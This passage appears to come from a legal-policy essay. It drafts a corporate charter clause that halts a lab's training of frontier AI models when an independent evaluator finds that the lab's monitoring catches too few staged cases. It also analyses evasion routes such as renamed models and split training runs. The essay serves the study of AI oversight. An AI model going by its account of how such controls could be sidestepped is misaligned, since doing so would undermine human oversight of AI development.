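This structure follows a published proposal by Pachocki, who, as Kaplan summarizes it, suggested that each lab commit not to cross a capability limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a milestone. Pachocki's limits would rely partly on loss. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI measures loss on a dataset of its own internal source code, which would make it awkward for an outside evaluator to use. The illustration uses research ability instead. Kaplan considers it essential that AI systems not improve themselves without human oversight, and two of the three quantities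 that Anthropic has proposed to publish are the share of AI research that AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has proposed a charter clause or the numbers in paragraph 2.

The next paragraph deals with form and delivery:

> 3. A Halt Finding must be in writing, dated and signed, and must name the model and include the words "This is a Halt Finding." The Evaluator delivers it by leaving it at the corporation's registered office in Delaware and posting it on the Evaluator's public website. The corporation may require the Evaluator to keep evidence confidential, but may not delay or alter the finding.

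The Evaluator can deliver the document to the registered office even if the company's executives don't answer their email. Stockholders learn from the posting that a halt is coming.

The finding and its evidence need different treatment, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows. The review examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still freely publish its main conclusions about risk. A stop clause can work on the same terms because its trigger is the determination, not the evidence behind it.

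> 4. A halt begins at noon, Wilmington time, on the second day after the Evaluator completes delivery.

Naming an hour avoids an argument about whether "two days" means 48 hours or two full working days. The delay lets engineers save their work and shut the computers down in order.

The longest paragraph contains the ban:

> 5. During a halt, the corporation has no power to train a Covered Model, even if the training began before the halt, and no director or officer may approve such training. "Training" means running any process that changes a model's parameters. A "Covered Model" is (a) the model named in the Halt Finding; (b) any model the corporation makes from it or trains on its output; or (c) any other model whose total training, past and planned, exceeds 10^25 operations, counting related runs as one. The names the corporation gives to models and processes do not affect this Article.

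The words "has no power" also protect the ban from private contracts. A large investor might use section 122(18) to get the company to promise that training will continue. The charter overrides such a promise only where the two conflict, and a general statement of the board's authority does not create a conflict. In *Seavitt*, Laster quotes the legislature's explanation that a charter can block these contracts by stating that the company lacks the power to make them. Paragraph 5 instead removes the company's power to train, so a promise to keep training would directly contradict it.

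The phrase "counting related runs as one" resembles wording in N-able's stockholders agreement, which required the investors' consent to any "transaction or series of related transactions" above a dollar limit. Without this phrase, a company could train two halves of one system with 6 × 10^24 operations each and stay below the threshold. Together, the runs use 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds the threshold.

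Paragraph 5 does not restrict deployment. The company could keep selling the model named in the finding and could use it to write code for the next one. Founders who feared the model's use more than its further training would have to add a ban on use, with its own definitions.

A total ban on training would also prevent engineers from fixing the problem, so the clause needs an exception:

> 6. During a halt, the corporation may train a Covered Model to make it safer or easier to monitor, if it tells the Evaluator before each run and all such runs together use no more than 10^23 operations in a calendar month.

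The cap limits how much ordinary training a company could disguise as safety work. A cluster of 50,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would use up the monthly allowance in about 83 minutes. Under the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the allowance would be enough to adjust a 600-billion-parameter model on about 28 billion tokens of text, which is useful for repairs but far too little to train a new frontier model. The company has to notify the Evaluator but does not need its permission, so the Evaluator still only makes findings.

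> 7. The corporation shall not allow any company it controls to do what this Article forbids, pay anyone else to do it, or supply computers, data or model parameters for it.

N-able's investors had the same concern and listed actions "by the Company or any of its Subsidiaries". Because a parent's charter does not bind a subsidiary directly, paragraph 7 limits how the parent uses its control and resources. A cautious company would also copy the article into the charter of any subsidiary that trains models.

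> 8. The halt ends at noon, Wilmington time, on the second day after the Evaluator delivers, in the same way, a signed Release Finding that the corporation's monitoring detected at least 990 of the 1,000 cases in a new test with the named model. The board may not end the halt.

The halt therefore ends when oversight improves, even though the model is as capable as before. This matches Pachocki's proposal and the one by Altman and Brockman that Constantin describes.

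The last paragraph covers an Evaluator that is missing, idle or shut out:

> 9. (a) The corporation shall give the Evaluator the same access to models, records and staff that its own risk assessment team has. If the Evaluator delivers a signed statement that the corporation failed to give that access within ten days of a written request, a halt begins as if the statement were a Halt Finding. The halt ends when the Evaluator delivers a statement that it has the access.
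>
> (b) An Evaluator that publishes no test of the corporation's models for 180 days loses its position.
>
> (c) While there is no Evaluator, the corporation may finish training runs already under way but may not start to train a Covered Model.

The remedy depends on who caused the problem. A company that refuses access must halt all training. The standard of access resembles the one Anthropic plans for its embedded evaluators. If both testing organizations close, the company has done nothing wrong, so it may finish its current runs. It must then persuade its stockholders to amend the charter to name a new Evaluator.

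An Evaluator's silence for 180 days is not obviously an "event", but the statute's definition of "facts" is open-ended, and anyone can check a public website for a test report. The rule is harshest if both organizations disappear during a halt, because nobody could then issue a Release Finding and training could resume only after an amendment.

### A timeline for the finished clause

A hypothetical company has this article in its charter and the cluster of 50,000 chips described above. It has finished Model 7 and is training Model 8.

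| Date in 2027 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May 3 | The company starts a 60-day training run for Model 8 |
| June 4 | The Alder Institute finishes testing Model 7, which completed 57 of 100 tasks; the company's monitoring detected 962 of 1,000 cases |
| June 8, 4 p.m. | Alder leaves a signed Halt Finding at the registered office |
| June 9, 9 a.m. | Alder posts the finding on its website, which completes delivery |
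| June 11, noon | The halt begins on day 40 of the run, and Model 8's training stops |
| September 20 | Alder delivers a Release Finding after new monitoring detects 993 of 1,000 cases |
| September 22, noon | The halt ends after 103 days |

Model 8's training run has used about 6.8 × 10^25 operations when the halt begins. The model falls under part (c) of the definition of a Covered Model, so the run must stop even though Alder never tested the model. If the company restarts the run as soon as the halt ends, training will finish around October 12 instead of July 1.

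In the week between the end of the tests and the start of the halt, the cluster can perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations at full pace, more than the threshold for a Covered Model. Paragraph 4 accounts for part of that week, but most of it comes from Alder's own paperwork, for which the clause sets no deadline.

### Five disputes

Alder might not deliver its finding until July 2, the day after Model 8's initial training ends. The halt would then begin at noon on July 4. Paragraph 4 applies only from that hour, so the company would not have breached it by completing the run. But the reinforcement learning that normally follows would change the model's parameters, so paragraph 5 would forbid it and leave the company with a raw model that few customers want.

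The clause doesn't settle whether test results can become too old. If the company had replaced its monitoring system in late June, Alder's finding would describe a system no longer in use. Paragraph 2 refers to the tests in the past tense and sets no time limit, so the finding would probably still count, and the company would have to ask for a new test. A drafter could require the tests to be done within the 30 days before delivery.

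**A qualified finding.** Evaluators rarely state their conclusions as plainly as a charter clause requires. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary on METR's assessment, gives as the main result what "most" of the METR staff involved judged "likely". METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Under the illustrative clause, a report that most of Alder's staff think Model 7 could "likely" complete half the tasks would not start a halt. Paragraph 2 requires that the model "completed" them, and paragraph 3 requires the words "This is a Halt Finding."

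If Alder includes those words and the necessary counts but adds that it has only moderate confidence in the result, the halt begins, because the clause does not require certainty. If it includes the words but reports only 48 completed tasks out of 100, the document contradicts the definition and has no effect. A model that finished a task with a small error would be a harder case, because the clause does not define "completed". A court would probably accept any reasonable grading by Alder, since the trigger is Alder's statement, but the company could argue that such an important word needed a definition.

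**A renamed model.** On June 14, three days into the halt, the company copies Model 8's parameters into a project called Harbor and starts to "calibrate" it. Under paragraph 5, the halt clearly covers this work despite the new names, because calibration changes the parameters and the total for the related runs is already above 10^25 operations.

A small model that the company trains from scratch on public web pages is a harder case. By 2027, some of those pages will contain text that Model 7 wrote for customers. Read literally, part (b) of the definition would cover even a tiny translation model, because the company would be training it on Model 7's output. A court might reject that reading as absurd, or might apply the words as written. Limiting part (b) to output that the company "knowingly collected for training" would remove most of the doubt. The word "related" could also be disputed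 if two teams build separate models and management decides only later to combine them.

**A changed method.** In August, Alder replaces its research tasks because developers have started training models on them. The halt test stays the same, since paragraph 2 fixes the minimum number of tasks, their length and the pass mark, but leaves the choice of tasks to Alder. If Alder switched to 20-hour tasks, its findings would no longer meet the definition.

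A halt would become less likely if Alder changed its method and started timing skilled people who use AI tools, as most researchers now do. A task that took 40 hours without those tools might take 10 with them, so many hard tasks would become too short to count. The clause refers only to "a skilled person", which could reasonably mean someone with or without AI help, and the difference in results between the two readings would grow every year. Adding the words "without the help of AI" would remove the ambiguity.

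**A board that disagrees.** The company's scientists might conclude that Alder's staged cases were unrealistic and that the monitoring works well. Even if the directors believed them in good faith, they would have no authority to continue, because paragraph 2 makes Alder's statement the trigger, paragraph 5 removes the directors' authority and paragraph 8 forbids them to end the halt. They could show Alder the evidence and ask for another test, propose an amendment, or go to court if someone had forged the statement or bribed Alder's staff. No Delaware decision settles whether a court would set aside an honest but obvious mistake, such as a test of the wrong company's model.

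In the opposite case, the board thinks Model 8 is dangerous and Alder does not. The clause leaves the directors free to stop on their own judgment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a commitment of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely. That promise depends on the company's own belief, so it could not settle a disagreement with an outside evaluator.

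### Moving control instead of forbidding training

Preferred stockholders often gain board seats after a company misses its dividends. A charter could use the same technique for AI safety by giving a safety trust one share of a special class, here called Class S, when the company is founded:

> Once the Evaluator delivers a Halt Finding, the board shall have eight additional seats, and the holder of the Class S share may fill them. The seats end when the Evaluator delivers a Release Finding.

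If the board normally has seven members, the trust's eight additional directors would form a majority of the fifteen. The finding transfers the decision about training to people the trust has chosen, without forbidding training.

| | Ban on training | Shift of control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of the June finding | Model 8's run stops on June 11 | The trust may fill eight seats; the run continues |
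| Who decides whether to train | The charter has already decided | The enlarged board |
| If the finding is mistaken | Training waits for a Release Finding or an amendment | The new directors can let training continue |
| If an unforeseen danger appears | The clause may not cover it | The new directors can act on it |
| Who can enforce it | Someone entitled to sue | The trust, which controls the board |
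| Likeliest failure | A dispute over wording, or nobody sues | The trust or its directors choose to continue |

The second design has stronger legal support, from section 151(a) and *Bicoastal*. No comparable decision supports a charter that shuts down a line of business.

The new directors can also tailor their response to the circumstances more closely than a rule would allow. They could stop Model 8, withdraw Model 7 from sale and dismiss an executive who had hidden test results, or they could decide after a week of study that the test was wrong. They would also have access to the company's internal records.

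But this design is slower. If the trust filled the seats on June 16 and the enlarged board met on June 25, Model 8 would already be on day 54 of its 60-day run. The directors might then let it finish. They would owe stockholders the same duties as any other director, and they would face the pressures that led OpenAI to take Sam Altman back in 2023, a reversal that, Variant notes, required no change in the company's formal structure.

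The choice of trustees therefore matters more than the wording. Anthropic's trust shows the difficulty of choosing them, although its power over the board does not depend on a finding about a model. Anthropic told investors in its October filing that the trust was meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Lichtenberg lists four trustees: the head of a global health organization, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist who advises the government. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That is one commentator's opinion, and trustees with these backgrounds could choose cautious directors. Still, founders who want a finding to stop training should ask the proposed trustees what they would do when one is made.

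Trustees also need financial independence from the company. Variant criticizes OpenAI's arrangement because the nonprofit that controls the company also owns a stake in it worth about $130 billion, so the nonprofit would lose money by holding the company back. Anthropic's trust has no such stake, but loops points to another weakness. The charter in force before the public offering did not let stockholders convert the trust's share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. However, the agreement that governs the trust is not public, and loops presumes that it lets a large majority of stockholders dissolve the trust, which would weaken the charter's protection.

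The second design has one clear advantage over a ban, which is that the trust could use its class vote to block the repeal of its own powers. A general ban on training lacks this protection because it belongs to no class of stock, but a company could add something similar by requiring the Class S holder's consent to any change to it.

The two designs also work well together. The finding could halt training at once and give the trust its seats, and after 60 days the enlarged board could decide whether to continue the halt. The automatic halt would prevent the company from finishing Model 8 while the trust was choosing directors, and the board's later review would limit the harm from a bad test. Paragraph 8 forbids the board to end a halt, so the drafter would have to change it to let the board do so with the agreement of a majority of the trust's directors. Without that requirement, one of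 the trust's eight directors could join the seven original members and restart training.

Investors may resist either design. Variant, which invests in startups, writes that each such control can make a company harder to finance, but that investors accept a limited veto over listed actions more readily than an open-ended one. If so, they might object less to the ban than to a change in control of the whole board, because the ban affects only training and only under stated conditions.

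### Amendment, lawsuits and evidence

Section 102(d) permits the condition in a stop clause, but it does not prevent stockholders from removing the clause. Companies often fail to guard against this. Variant cites a 2024 study in which the law professor Jens Dammann examined all nineteen public benefit corporations then trading on US markets. Only four required a heightened vote to weaken their stated mission, although thirteen of the other fifteen required one to change other parts of their charters.

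Even a heightened vote can miss an escape route. In *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk* (2024), as Variant recounts, the Court of Chancery let the advertising technology company move its incorporation to Nevada on a simple majority, because its two-thirds requirement did not mention such a move. A stop clause needs a lock that covers these other routes:

> 10. The corporation shall not change or remove this Article by amendment, merger, conversion or a move to another state without 80% of the votes of all outstanding stock.

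In a company with voting shares like Anthropic's, the founders' 50.1% would no longer be enough to repeal the clause. Public stockholders, who would share the other 49.9%, could block repeal if holders of a little over 40% of their votes opposed it or did not vote. This would give them unusual influence, since Anthropic has warned its Class A holders that they generally cannot affect the outcome of stockholder votes. But they could also block a sensible correction to the clause. Paragraph 10 would not prevent repeal if the founders and most other investors wanted to resume training.

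Section 102(d) also leaves open who may sue. The Evaluator will usually know more about a breach than anyone else, but its role under the clause does not make it a stockholder. Giving it a single share when the company is founded would let it ask a court, as a stockholder, to stop an act beyond the company's powers, and would hardly affect its independence.

As Variant explains, only stockholders with at least 2% of a public benefit corporation's shares, or at least $2 million of its stock if it is listed, can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against the public benefit. This threshold should not apply to a lawsuit over a stop clause, which would enforce a specific ban rather than that duty. The company might still argue that the case was really about balancing, but a more precise definition of the forbidden training in the charter would weaken that argument.

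Finally, a stockholder needs evidence that the company is breaking the halt, and section 102(d) doesn't provide any. Paragraph 9 gives access only to the Evaluator. Anthropic's third proposed measurement, how a lab divides its computing power among different uses, could help. The charter could require the company to publish every month the number of operations it had used to train Covered Models, and let the Evaluator check the figure against the computers' usage logs. During a halt, that number should never exceed 10^23. Training Model 8 at its normal pace would use about 17 times that many in a single day, so even a rough monthly figure would expose an attempt to continue training at that pace, unless the company falsified its logs.
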